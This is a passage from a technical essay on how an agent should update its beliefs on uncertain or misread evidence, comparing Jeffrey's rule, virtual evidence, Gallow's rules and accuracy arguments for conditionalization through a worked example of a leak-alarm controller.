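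Kosoy and Appel also change the update so that the agent keeps to its original plan. Each member of their set has two parts, a measure over what can still happen and a constant for the utility the agent would have received in the branches that a reading rules out. When the alarm shows red, the agent keeps each member's probability of red and adds the expected utility of the green branch to that member's constant. It then rescales the set as a whole, rather than each member separately.

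For the alarm that may be wired backwards, with a plan to carry on if it shows green, the worst expected costs after a red reading are as follows (before the final rescaling, which does not affect the choice):

| Update | Carry on | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability function separately | 50 | 30 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 10 | 33.6 |

The infra-Bayesian controller carries on as it had planned. If the alarm is accurate, a leak is more likely when it shows red and less likely when it shows green, and the constant keeps the lower risk under green in the calculation. The controller no longer has a reason to pay to avoid looking at the alarm.

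In return, the agent has to keep track of what it would have done, and how well it would have fared, if the reading had been different. It also inherits the overcaution of the worst-case rule. If a hypothesis is so broad that the worst environment is equally bad whatever the agent does, the agent has no reason to prefer any action. But a hypothesis that is too narrow may exclude the real environment, and then the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a controller whose only hypothesis is that the lamp's false-alarm rate lies between 0.02 and 0.3 has no guarantee if a loose wire turns the lamp red half the time.

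## When the agent is unsure which reading it saw

The calculations so far assume that the controller registers the lamp's colour correctly, but steam, distance or tiredness can make it register the wrong one. A controller that allows for this has to make two uncertain inferences, first from the colour it registered to the colour the lamp showed, and then from that colour to the state of the pipe.

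### Misreading as a second noisy channel

An agent that knows how often it misreads a sensor needs no new rule. Suppose the controller mistakes one colour for the other in 5% of looks, whatever the condition of the pipe. During a leak, it can register red because the lamp is red and it reads the lamp correctly, or because the lamp is green and it misreads it. The same two routes exist when there is no leak:

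P(registers red | leak) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

P(registers red | no leak) = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.

These are the combined hit rate and false-alarm rate of the lamp and the controller's eyesight. A registered red now has a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 18, and the probability of a leak is 0.086/(0.086 + 0.0855) = 0.501 instead of 0.667. This is still above 0.3, so the controller should still shut down. If the controller misread the lamp on more than about 16.6% of looks, the probability of a leak after a registered red would be below 0.3, and the controller should carry on.

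Misreading the lamp does harm mainly by adding false alarms. It lowers the hit rate only from 0.9 to 0.86 but nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, because the lamp is usually green and the controller can misread any green as red. For the same reason, a controller that reads 95% of lamps correctly should be only 75% sure, after registering red, that the lamp was red (0.135 × 0.95/0.1715 = 0.748).

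Even if the lamp never made an error, a registered red would raise the probability of a leak only to 0.68, because the agent could still misread the colour, which limits the likelihood ratio to 0.95/0.05 = 19. With the original lamp, a second look that also registers red raises the probability from 0.501 to 0.655 if the misreadings are independent. Further looks at the same lit lamp can never raise it past 0.667, because they only help establish the lamp's colour, and the lamp itself may be wrong.

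### Two ways to use "80% red"

Often the agent has no such error rate. Suppose the controller glimpses the lamp through steam and is 80% sure that it was red. Richard Jeffrey discussed cases like this in 1965, using the example of an object seen by candlelight. He doubted that the observer could name any claim that the glimpse had made certain, so there was nothing to conditionalize on.

The rule that bears his name starts from the probabilities the agent has after the glimpse, P′. By the ordinary laws of probability,

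P′(leak) = P′(leak | red) × P′(red) + P′(leak | green) × P′(green).

If the glimpse bears on the pipe only through the lamp's colour, the conditional probabilities stay as they were, at 0.667 for red and 0.012 for green. This assumption is called rigidity. Jeffrey's rule then gives

P′(leak) = 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.536.

Rigidity fails if, for example, the controller also hears a hiss during the glimpse, because the hiss makes a leak more probable whatever colour the lamp is. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) show that without rigidity, Jeffrey's rule conflicts with their norm that an agent should minimise the inaccuracy of its beliefs, and they describe the rule that the norm requires instead.

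Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, from 1988, treats the glimpse as the reading of an extra sensor pointed at the lamp. "80% red" then means that a glimpse like this one is four times as probable if the lamp is red as if it is green. The odds of a leak are

(1/9) × (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 3.7/10.35,

which is a probability of 0.263. So the controller shuts the plant down if it uses Jeffrey's rule and keeps it running if it uses virtual evidence, after the same glimpse and with the same threshold of 0.3.

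The two calculations differ in whether the 80% already includes the prior probability of red, which was 0.135 before the glimpse. Jeffrey's rule takes 80% as the controller's final probability that the lamp was red, with the prior included. With virtual evidence, the 80% represents the evidence from the glimpse alone, and the controller still has to combine it with the prior, which gives a probability of only 0.384.

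To raise the probability of red from 0.135 to 0.8, a glimpse needs a likelihood ratio of

(0.8/0.2) / (0.135/0.865) ≈ 25.6.

Virtual evidence with a ratio of 25.6 to 1 also gives a leak probability of 0.536. Chan and Darwiche showed in 2005 how to convert either kind of input into the other, so the methods don't conflict mathematically. The remaining question is what the person who reports "80%" means.

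Suppose the steam is so thick that the controller sees nothing and reports "50-50". If this report is treated as a weight, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the probability of a leak stays at 0.1. If it is treated as a final verdict on whether the lamp was red, the probability of a leak becomes 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.012 = 0.34, and the controller shuts down the plant with no new evidence of a leak. A glimpse that shows nothing should leave the probability of red at 13.5%.

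### Correction and improvement

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares the two rules on a medical test with the same rates as the lamp, 0.9 and 0.05. The disease has a prior probability of 1%, and somebody reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain it is positive. A definite positive would raise the probability of disease to 15%. Jeffrey's rule gives 12% and virtual evidence gives 3%.

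Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's method as improvement. In correction, the agent replaces its predicted probability with the 80% and adjusts its other beliefs to fit, so it learns nothing if the new probability matches its prediction. In improvement, the agent combines the evidence with what it already believes, and evidence that is equally likely either way changes nothing. Jacobs concedes that this distinction is still a vague guide to which rule to use.

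The choice is clearer when the report comes from somebody else. If an inspector who has all the controller's information and more says that the lamp is 80% likely to be red, the controller should adopt that figure and apply Jeffrey's rule. Jacobs mentions a multi-agent system whose designers require each agent to replace its own belief about a shared variable with the belief another agent sends it. If the inspector knows nothing about leaks or lamps and is only describing a glimpse, the controller should treat the figure as a weight, because adopting it would discard the controller's own knowledge that red is rare.

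Jeffrey's average is also the right calculation for a different problem. Suppose a plant has 100 pipes, each with its own lamp, and 80 of the lamps are clearly red. The controller should expect about 54 leaks, or an average probability of 0.536 per pipe. Here the 80% is the share of lamps that are red, and the controller is sure of each lamp's color.

*Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) develops this case with a disease that affects 5% of people. A test is positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 40% of those who do not. Of three tests, two are positive and one is negative. Updating separately on each result and averaging, as in Jeffrey's rule, gives a 7.3% probability of disease. Multiplying the likelihoods, as in Pearl's method, gives 4.3%. Jacobs links averaging to epidemiology, where each test is on a new person, and multiplying to clinical practice, where all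 three are on one patient.

Jacobs also sent the problem to about a hundred colleagues without saying whether the tests were on one person, and 17 replied. Those in AI mostly multiplied the likelihoods throughout. Those in medical statistics mostly treated the tests as independent draws from the population when they calculated how probable the results were. Nobody used the averaging rule to update, and three combined the population calculation with the single-patient update. Jacobs shows that this combination can make the observed results seem less probable after the agent updates on them than before.

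In an informal comparison, Jacobs finds 7.3% more sensible because more of the results are positive than the expected 42.5%. For a single patient, that reasoning is wrong. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 2.25, but a negative divides them by 6, because the test rarely misses the disease. Two positives and a negative therefore multiply the odds by 0.84, so the probability should fall. If the results came from three different people, 7.3% would be the correct probability that one of them, picked at random, has the disease.

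The gap is larger for the leak lamp. If three independent lamps show two reds and a green, the probability of a leak is 0.79 when they are all on one pipe, but averages 0.45 when each is on a different pipe.

### When misinterpreting the uncertainty matters

Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, add a third method, distributional evidence, which Tolpin and colleagues proposed in 2021. It takes "80% red" as a description of how the lamp behaves in the pipe's present state, whatever that is. Each state gets a likelihood equal to

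exp(0.8 × ln P(red | state) + 0.2 × ln P(green | state)),

up to a normalising constant that Tolpin and colleagues apparently leave out in practice. For the lamp this is 0.58 with a leak and 0.09 without, so the probability of a leak is 0.417. The method has the same effect as watching a lamp closely for 100 looks, seeing 80 reds, and then scaling the evidence down to the weight of a single look.

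| What "80% red" describes | Method | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's final belief about the colour | Jeffrey's rule | 0.536 |
| The weight of the glimpse alone | Virtual evidence, 4 to 1 | 0.263 |
| The mix of colours the lamp shows in the pipe's present state | Distributional evidence | 0.417 |

Munk and colleagues recommend taking the statement of uncertainty literally and choosing the method that fits its form. They present this as their view, not as a fundamental truth.

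They also point out that the inputs to Jeffrey's rule can contradict the agent's own model. They call an update consistent if a single joint distribution over the state, the reading and the glimpse can match both the original model and the stated uncertainty. Virtual evidence is always consistent because it only adds a new sensor to the model. Jeffrey's rule is consistent only if some set of likelihoods for the possible glimpses would produce the agent's reported verdicts through Bayes' theorem.

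The verdicts must therefore average out to the prior, which is 13.5% in the controller's model. If every glimpse left the controller either 80% or 20% sure that the lamp was red, the average would be at least 20% however often each verdict occurred, which is too high. Verdicts of 80% and 5% would be consistent with the prior if about 11% of glimpses produced the 80% verdict.

Two further conditions can make an inconsistency easier to expose. First, glimpses must not increase the reading's variance on average. Counting red as 1 and green as 0, the variance is 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.117 before the glimpse and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after a verdict of either 80% or 20%, so that controller fails this test too. Second, if an agent states a separate, independent uncertainty for each of several readings, each reading must depend on its own part of the state. Two lamps on one pipe break this condition because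 the colour of one is evidence about the colour of the other. The proof derives independence from the arrows in a network, so specially chosen probabilities can be exceptions to this second condition. Munk and colleagues say an agent can sometimes show that Jeffrey's rule is inconsistent with its model but usually cannot confirm that it is consistent.

Their three experiments measure how much the choice of method changes the answer. In the first, an unknown quantity has a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Measurements of it have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent is unsure which measurement it saw and knows it only as a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Calculating from these settings gives a posterior mean of 1.92 and standard deviation of 0.96 for Jeffrey's rule, 1.48 and 0.72 for virtual evidence, and 1.92 and 0.29 for distributional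 evidence. Distributional evidence gives the smallest standard deviation because, with Gaussian errors, it treats the centre of the bell curve as a reading the agent knows exactly.

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence give almost the same result when the prior is much vaguer and the bell curve for the measurement is half as wide. A vague prior adds little to the evidence, so the final probability is close to what the evidence alone would give. If red and green had been equally probable before the glimpse of the lamp, a final probability of 80% and evidence of 4 to 1 would have agreed exactly. The paper calls all three results indistinguishable here, but the formula in its appendix gives a narrower distributional result, with a standard deviation of 0.50 compared with 0.70.

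In the second experiment, a school exercise, a student times a ball falling one metre to estimate the strength of gravity, g. The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, and the student trusts it to within 0.03 seconds. The true value of g is about 9.81 m/s², which would give a time of 0.45 seconds. Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence both leave the true value well within the plausible range. Distributional evidence practically rules it out, because it ignores the stopwatch's 0.03-second error and allows only for a 0.005-second error from physics that the formula leaves out.

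The third example uses simulated data on a planet that passes in front of its star seven times. The agent knows the time of each passage to within 20 minutes. The three methods agree on three of the orbital quantities, but Jeffrey's rule gives a significantly different length for the planet's year than the other two. If the seven timing errors are independent, this example seems to violate the paper's condition on separate uncertainties, since all seven times depend on the same orbit.

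In all three experiments, Munk and colleagues define the uncertainty as a distribution over the true reading, which makes Jeffrey's rule correct by construction. The experiments can therefore show how far a misinterpretation moves the answer, but not which interpretation is right for real data. In the ball experiment, the student is unsure whether they pressed the button at the right moment. Most people would probably describe that as an error in the reading given the true time, which calls for virtual evidence.

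### Does the order of glimpses matter?

Suppose one glimpse leaves the controller 80% sure that the lamp was red, and a second glimpse of the same lamp leaves it 30% sure. Under Jeffrey's rule, the second estimate replaces the first, so the probability of a leak is 0.21 and the plant keeps running. If the glimpses come in the opposite order, the probability is 0.536 and the controller shuts the plant down. If the controller instead treats the glimpses as virtual evidence, it multiplies their likelihood ratios, 4 to 1 and 3 to 7, and the probability of a leak is 0.15 in either order.

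This happens because the verdicts were swapped and the glimpses were not, so it isn't a serious fault in Jeffrey's rule. A verdict of 30% that comes second already reflects the first glimpse, so the second glimpse must have been strong evidence for green. If that glimpse had come first, it would have lowered the probability of red from 0.135 to 0.016. The other glimpse would then have raised the probability to 0.3, and the controller would have ended up with the same belief.

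Carl Wagner proved a general version of this in 2002. Under weak conditions, two Jeffrey updates on different sets of possibilities give the same result in either order exactly when each experience has the same likelihood ratios whether it comes first or second. The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed in 1978 that each kind of experience should have fixed likelihood ratios.

Repeated glimpses are a problem for that proposal. The blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* discusses an example from Daniel Garber in which a glimpse of a tablecloth in dim light raises the probability that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4. A second, identical glimpse a moment later should hardly change anything. But if each glimpse multiplies the odds by the same ratio, the second would raise the probability to 0.64, and enough glimpses would make the person nearly certain of the colour without any better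 light.

The post argues that no rule can give the right update from only the agent's current beliefs about the tablecloth and the new experience. A probability of 0.4 could have come from an identical glimpse, a quite different one or none at all, and the right response to the next glimpse depends on which. A lamp that stays stuck once it has failed poses the same difficulty. Repeated looks in the same bad light share the same fault, and an agent can allow for this only if its model includes the light.

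Jacobs suggests in the 2018 paper that sensitivity to order may even be an advantage in a model of human thinking, because people who hear "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" form a different picture from people who hear the sentences in reverse. Even if that is true of people, it gives the controller no reason to let the order of two glimpses decide whether it shuts down the plant.

### Learning later that the light was bad

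In 2009, the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule lets an agent withdraw a belief properly when it learns that the viewing conditions were bad. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evening sun is shining on the panel. In sunlight, the lamp is equally likely to look red or green, whatever its true colour. The sun has nothing to do with the pipe or the lamp, so before the controller looks, sunlight and the lamp's true colour are independent.

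The lamp looks red, and the controller applies Jeffrey's rule with 80% for red. It then learns that the sun was on the panel. The glimpse was worthless, so the probability of a leak should return to 0.1. But by rigidity, the probability of sunlight is still 0.1 given red and 0.1 given green. The colour and the sunlight are therefore still independent, and learning about the sunlight leaves red at 80% and the leak at 0.536. If the controller had conditionalized on "the lamp is red", red would have stayed at probability 1.

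Weisberg's target is wider than lamps. He argues that these rules are incompatible with holism, the view that what an experience supports depends on what else the agent believes. Gallow (2014), in *How to learn from theory-dependent evidence; or commutativity and holism*, accepts the argument and proposes a new rule. An experience, on this account, gives the agent evidence with conditions attached. If the light is normal, the evidence is that the object is red. If the light is deceptive, there is no evidence about its colour. For background possibilities t₁, t₂ and so on, with evidence e₁, e₂ and so on, the rule is

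P′(H) = Σ P(H | tᵢ and eᵢ) × P(tᵢ).

In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees what looks like a red cube. She had thought red and green equally probable, and normal lighting 90% probable. The rule raises her probability for red to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. When she learns that a trick light was on, her probability for red falls back to 0.5.

Gallow shows that Sabeen would go wrong if she conditionalized on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". This would rule out normal lighting with a green cube and so raise her probability of trick lighting from 0.1 to 0.18, although a cube that looks red is no evidence of a trick. She would make the same shift if the cube looked green. A bookmaker could therefore charge her $99 before she looks for a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, and buy it back for $90 afterwards, whatever colour she sees.

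An agent who follows Gallow's rule avoids this loss. The standard Dutch Book strategy against agents that depart from conditionalization also does not work against her, because it requires Sabeen to become certain either that the conditional is true or that it is false, and no experience in the example makes her certain that the lighting is normal and the cube is green.

For the lamp, Gallow's rule gives a leak probability of 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61, and returns it to 0.1 when the controller learns about the sun. But 0.61 is too high, because the rule keeps the probability of sunlight at 0.1. The lamp is red in only 13.5% of looks, while sunlight makes it look red half the time, so a lamp that looks red is evidence of sunlight. The probability of sunlight should rise to 0.05/0.1715, or 0.29.

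Gallow adds a correction for this limitation. When the agent would have the same evidence under several background possibilities, it adjusts their probabilities by how well each one predicted that evidence. With or without sunlight, the controller has the evidence that the lamp looks red. The corrected rule therefore gives sunlight a probability of 0.29 and a leak a probability of 0.71 × 0.667 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 0.501.

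That figure is the same as for a controller that misreads 5% of looks, and for good reason. A 10% chance of sunlight that shows the wrong colour half the time is a 5% misreading rate. A controller that has a variable for sunlight in its model and conditionalizes on "the lamp looks red" gets 0.501 too, and it responds correctly to later news:

| Method | After the look | Then learns of sunlight | Then learns there was none |
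|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule on the colour, 80% red | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Gallow's rule without the correction | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.667 |
| Gallow's rule with the correction | 0.501 | 0.1 | 0.667 |
| Conditionalization with a variable for sunlight | 0.501 | 0.1 | 0.667 |

In the model, a second look adds no information if the sun makes the lamp appear the same colour every time, so the probability of a leak stays at 0.501. If the misreadings were independent, the second look would raise it to 0.655.

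Several philosophers have answered Weisberg along these lines. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to a set of possibilities for which rigidity clearly fails. Once the lamp looks red, learning of sunlight lowers the probability that it is red, so the glimpse has changed the conditional probabilities. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem for Jeffrey's rule, or for ranking theory and Dempster-Shafer theory, to which Weisberg had extended the argument. Brian Miller replies that conditionalization is only one part of learning from perception, and that the other part need not keep colour and lighting independent.

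Jeffrey's rule works if the agent applies it to combinations of colour and lighting instead of colour alone. Gallow's original rule is a case of this. Sabeen's result follows from Jeffrey's rule with a weight of 0.9 on "normal and red", 0.05 each on "trick and red" and "trick and green", and zero on "normal and green". Gallow adds an explanation of where the weights come from.

*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* points out a drawback of this reply. Part of the appeal of Jeffrey's rule was that the agent did not have to describe its experience in detail, and that advantage largely disappears if the agent has to distinguish every combination of colour, lighting, eyesight and possible dreaming.

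Gallow's own answer is that a variable for the lighting only moves the problem. Suppose Sabeen conditionalizes on "the cube appears red" and then learns that somebody may have given her a drug that makes her misjudge how things appear to her. If her model has no place for the drug, the news cannot undermine her belief about the appearance. She could add the drug and conditionalize on "the cube appears to appear red", but a critic could then suggest a further way for that to be false. (Whether the agent can ever be sure even of what it registered is a separate question.)

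The extra layers soon stop affecting the controller's first decision. For example, a 1% chance of a further fault that makes the registered colour random lowers the probability of a leak only from 0.501 to 0.490. Leaving this fault out of the model does harm later if the controller learns that the fault occurred and its model treats that news as irrelevant to the lamp. The controller then has to add the fault to its model and recompute from its original prior and its record of what it registered.

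An agent using Gallow's rule also needs a similar record, because applying the rule to one experience at a time can give different results depending on the order. Gallow proposes that the agent keep its initial probabilities, combine all the conditional evidence it has received, and update once on the combined evidence. An agent that keeps only its current belief state, as the standard tracking model allows, cannot do this, because that state completely summarizes the past only for questions the model already includes.

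## When the agent is mistaken about its evidence

Suppose the controller misreads the lamp in 5% of looks and has just registered red. Its probability of a leak becomes 0.667 if it conditionalizes on "the lamp is red" and 0.501 if it conditionalizes on "I registered red". Conditionalization doesn't settle which is right, because it is a rule for responding to evidence, not for deciding what the evidence is. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an agent's evidence, whether a reasonable agent can be wrong about its own evidence, and whether such an agent should still conditionalize.

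### Transparent and opaque evidence

In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) calls evidence transparent if the agent is certain in advance that it will learn the evidence if and only if the evidence is true. All other evidence is opaque. For a controller that sometimes misreads the lamp, "the lamp is red" is opaque, because the lamp can be red without the controller learning that it is.

Suppose a person opens their eyes and seems to see a hand. Either there is a hand or a demon is deceiving them. According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a person's evidence is what they know. Someone who sees a real hand has the evidence that there is a hand, while a deceived person has only the evidence that they seem to see one. The deceived person can't tell which evidence they have, because for all they know, there is a hand and they have learned that there is. Epistemologists call people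 who think such cases are possible externalists and people who reject them internalists.

An externalist of this kind would distinguish two cases that the controller can't tell apart. If the lamp is red and the controller reads it correctly, its evidence is "the lamp is red" and the probability of a leak is 0.667. If the lamp is green and the controller misreads it as red, its evidence is only "I registered red" and the probability is 0.501.

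The standard example of opaque evidence is Williamson's unmarked clock. Someone glimpses a distant clock face with no marks and learns roughly where the hand points. *Accurate Updating* (Schultheis 2025) gives a version in which a viewer of a clock that reads 4:05 learns that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06. If the clock had read 4:06, they would have learned that the time was between 4:05 and 4:07. The viewer at 4:05 can't rule out that it is 4:06, so they can't be certain what their evidence is.

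Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, sets out the argument behind the example as a conflict between three assumptions:

- The most the viewer learns is that the hand lies somewhere between two positions, a and b.
- The viewer knows that if the hand were exactly at b, the glimpse would not have shown that it was no further than b.
- Anyone who has a piece of evidence also has the evidence that they have it.

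Suppose the viewer learns that the hand is no further than b. The last assumption implies that their evidence includes the fact that they learned this. They can then use the middle assumption to infer that the hand is not exactly at b, which is more than the first assumption allows them to learn. Williamson gives up the last assumption, while others, including Bernhard Salow, keep it and reject the middle one.

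### The accuracy argument for conditionalization

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that an agent that wants accurate beliefs should plan to conditionalize. They compare plans the agent could make before it gets its evidence. A plan specifies what probabilities the agent will adopt in response to each thing it might learn. The plan's expected accuracy is the average accuracy of those probabilities across all the ways the world might be, weighted by the agent's current probability for each. The measure of accuracy has to be strictly proper, which means that an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any others. The Brier score, which uses squared error, is strictly proper.

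Suppose for a moment that the controller never misreads the lamp. Two thirds of the cases in which the lamp is red are leaks. If the controller adopts the probability x in those cases, its average squared error is

0.667 × (1 − x)² + 0.333 × x²,

which is lowest at x = 0.667. The same reasoning gives 0.012 for green. Since the controller can choose its response to each colour separately, no plan that responds to the colour does better than conditionalizing on it.

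Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, found that this argument applies only in some situations. The formula averages over the cases in which the lamp is red, but an agent that follows the plan adopts 0.667 in the cases in which it learns that the lamp is red. These are the same cases only if the agent is certain that exactly one of the claims it might learn is true, and that whatever it learns is true. She proves that both conditions hold only if all the evidence the agent might receive is transparent.

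Ordinary learning often violates these conditions. Somebody who turns on a radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also rain there without their learning it. Treating the radio's report as the evidence, instead of the rain, doesn't help, because the radio might report rain while they hear only static.

Schoenfield shows that if evidence can be opaque, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on having learned the claim instead of on the claim itself. The proof is the same as before, except that it sorts cases by what the agent learns instead of by what is true. Matthias Hild had defended this rule in 1998, and other philosophers call it auto-epistemic conditionalization or metaconditionalization.

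The lamp shows what is at stake. If "learning that the lamp is red" means registering red, Schoenfield's rule gives 0.501. These are the expected squared errors for a controller that misreads 5% of looks:

| What the controller does | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Keeps the prior of 0.1 and ignores the lamp | 0.090 |
| Believes 0.667 whenever the lamp is red and 0.012 whenever it is green | 0.040 |
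| Believes 0.667 whenever it registers red and 0.012 whenever it registers green | 0.061 |
| Believes 0.501 whenever it registers red and 0.017 whenever it registers green | 0.057 |

"Believe 0.667 whenever the lamp is red" would be the best of these plans if the controller could follow it. But a controller that misreads some green lamps as red can't, and if it tries, it gets the error in the third row.

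Schoenfield claims only that if the rational rule is the one that maximizes expected accuracy, then it is her rule. Anyone who accepts that the rational rule maximizes expected accuracy must also accept that a rational agent is always certain of what it has learned. She generalizes this to show that, on this view, whatever facts about its situation determine what an agent should believe, a rational agent is certain of those facts if and only if they are true. A philosopher who finds this implausible has a reason to doubt that rationality consists in maximizing expected accuracy.

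Her proof works for any account of learning, and on some accounts the rule is very strange. Suppose that learning means coming to know, as Williamson holds. The controller then learns only "I registered red" exactly when it has misread a green lamp. If it conditionalizes on having learned only that, it becomes certain that the lamp is green and lowers the probability of a leak to 0.012. By the same reasoning, the person deceived by the demon should conclude that there is no hand. These beliefs would be very accurate, but someone who can't tell the two cases apart could reach them only by luck.

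### Rules that an agent can carry out

Aaron Bronfman suggested in 2014 that the comparison should include only rules that the agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that an agent may have false but reasonable beliefs about its abilities. If the choice of rules depends on its actual abilities, the agent may have no way of knowing which rule it should follow. If the choice depends on its beliefs about its abilities, the results can be absurd. A parent who reasonably believes they can't help thinking their child is the best player on the team would then be required to think so, even if they can in fact judge the evidence competently.

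She also argues that Greaves and Wallace were interested in an ideal processor of information. To conditionalize on "I learned P", such an agent only has to put "I learned that" in front of P, which is no harder than drawing any other consequence from P. This is a good reply for an agent that always starts from the right P, but the misreading controller starts from the wrong one.

Schultheis distinguishes adopting a rule from following it. Someone who looks at the clock at 4:05 may adopt conditionalization, mistake their evidence for "between 4:05 and 4:07", and conditionalize on the wrong claim. The accuracy argument against conditionalization usually assumes that an agent follows any available rule it adopts, which an externalist should deny. Schultheis therefore proposes scoring a rule by the beliefs the agent would actually have if it adopted the rule.

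This does not save conditionalization. Schultheis gives a new argument, which assumes only that the inaccuracy measure meets standard conditions and that small changes in a probability make small changes in its inaccuracy. If the agent is confident enough that it would succeed in following metaconditionalization, it will expect a variant of that rule to be more accurate than conditionalization. So an externalist does have to give up either conditionalization or the idea that the rational rule is the most accurate one.

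A simplified clock shows why some mistakes are tolerable. Suppose the clock shows only whole minutes, all equally likely, and the viewer takes their evidence to be one minute too early or too late with a probability of 10% each. The error below is the sum of squared errors over all the minutes:

| Rule | Belief if the viewer takes the evidence to be "4:04 to 4:06" | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
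| Conditionalization | One third for each of the three minutes | 0.67 |
| Metaconditionalization | Certain that it is 4:05 | 0.40 |
| Gallow's rule | 0.8 for 4:05 and 0.1 each for 4:04 and 4:06 | 0.34 |

Metaconditionalization makes the viewer certain that the time is 4:05, because the viewer has that evidence only at that minute. It is perfectly accurate when the viewer identifies the evidence correctly and badly wrong otherwise. It beats conditionalization as long as the viewer is mistaken less than a third of the time. But a viewer who knows they make such mistakes shouldn't be certain of the minute, and the rule in the last row accounts for those mistakes.

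Gallow designed that rule for an agent that knows it may respond to its experience incorrectly. Suppose experience might teach the agent any of several claims f, and the agent in fact updates on e. Its new probability for H should be

P′(H) = Σ P(H | experience taught f) × P(experience taught f | the agent updates on e),

summed over all the claims f. For the lamp, this gives 0.748 × 0.667 + 0.252 × 0.012 = 0.501, where 0.748 is the probability that the lamp was red given that the controller registered red. The rule therefore also supplies the weight that Jeffrey's rule leaves open. An agent that is certain never to make a mistake gets the same answer as from metaconditionalization. Gallow proves that, for a broad class of accuracy measures, this is the most accurate strategy available to an agent that controls what it tries to believe but not whether it succeeds.

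In the lamp example, Gallow's rule gives the same result as conditionalizing on "I registered red" because misreadings do not depend on whether the pipe is leaking. Suppose instead that steam from a leak makes the controller misread the lamp 40% of the time during leaks and 5% otherwise. Conditionalizing on "I registered red" then gives a leak probability of 0.40, while Gallow's rule gives 0.45. The rule leaves the probability of a leak given the lamp's colour unchanged, so it can't account for a misreading being evidence of a leak. A controller with a good model of its own misreadings should use 0.40.

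In *Best Laid Plans*, Topey examines another proposed repair. Schoenfield, in a 2015 paper, and later Robert Steel suggested that an agent should choose the plan that would be best to make, given the mistakes it is likely to make in carrying it out, instead of the plan that would be best to follow. For example, someone who is always half an hour late might do well to plan to leave at 10 in order to leave at 10:30. Topey argues that this doesn't change which rule is rational. He counts a rule as available only if the agent can reasonably be sure that it will succeed in following it, and claims that the best available rule to follow is always also the best one to plan to follow.

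In the lamp case, the controller can't be sure of having a credence of 0.667 exactly when the lamp is red, so that rule is unavailable. If it can be sure of having a credence of 0.501 whenever it registers red, then doing so is the best rule both to follow and to make. Topey thinks the dispute is about how ideal an agent the theory should describe. Greaves and Wallace chose an agent whose only limitation is a lack of information, but the accuracy argument doesn't require that choice.

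### Defending conditionalization with opaque evidence

Zendejas Medina accepts that evidence may be opaque and defends conditionalization anyway. The accuracy argument shows at most that an agent should plan to update in a certain way. Concluding that the agent should actually update that way also requires a principle about which plans an agent must carry out. The best plan is to believe every truth and no falsehood, but nobody is irrational for failing to carry it out.

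Zendejas Medina's explanation is that an agent has to carry out a plan only when it has learned that the plan's condition holds. After learning E, it should do what it earlier judged best if E is true. It need not do what it judged best if it learns E, because it may not have learned that it learned E. A controller whose evidence is only "I registered red" should therefore have a credence of 0.501. The plan that would lower its credence to 0.012 has the condition "I learned only that I registered red", and the controller has not learned that this condition holds. He uses the principle to develop two new arguments for conditionalization, one based on accuracy and one on planning how to act.

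This avoids the absurd figure of 0.012, but an externalist who follows Williamson still has to say that the controller should assign a probability of 0.667 in one case and 0.501 in another that it can't distinguish from the first. If the action threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the controller would have to shut down in the first case and carry on in the second. That may be a defensible standard for judging the controller's beliefs afterwards, but an engineer couldn't program the controller to meet it.

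In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Horowitz (2025) argues that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition. A person naturally judges a plan by how it will turn out if they carry it out. Suppose you plan to believe that Horowitz's new pet is green if it is a lizard. You will carry out this plan only if you learn that the pet is a lizard, so you should evaluate the plan assuming that you learn this. This reasoning already leads to Schoenfield's rule.

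You will also have carried out the plan only if you come to hold the belief, and holding it can affect whether it is true. In one of Horowitz's examples, she is choosing between a red salamander and a spotted one and wants you to be right. If you believe the pet is red, she will buy the red one, and if you are undecided, she will toss a coin. When you learn that the pet is a salamander, the sensible response seems to be a probability of 0.5 for each colour, but a plan to be certain that it is red would make you perfectly accurate. Assuming that you will carry out the rational plan also means assuming that you will respond rationally, so you can't take account of evidence that you won't.

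Horowitz concludes that the mistake is treating conditionalization as a plan. To assess a disposition, one can ask how likely the pet is to be green given that it is a lizard, without supposing that anybody learns or believes this. The salamander example is a problem for evaluating beliefs by their expected accuracy, but it has less bearing on the lamp, because registering red does not change the lamp's colour or make a leak more likely. What the controller learns does depend on how well it reads the lamp, so a designer needs to include this when assessing the controller.

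### Planning to deceive oneself

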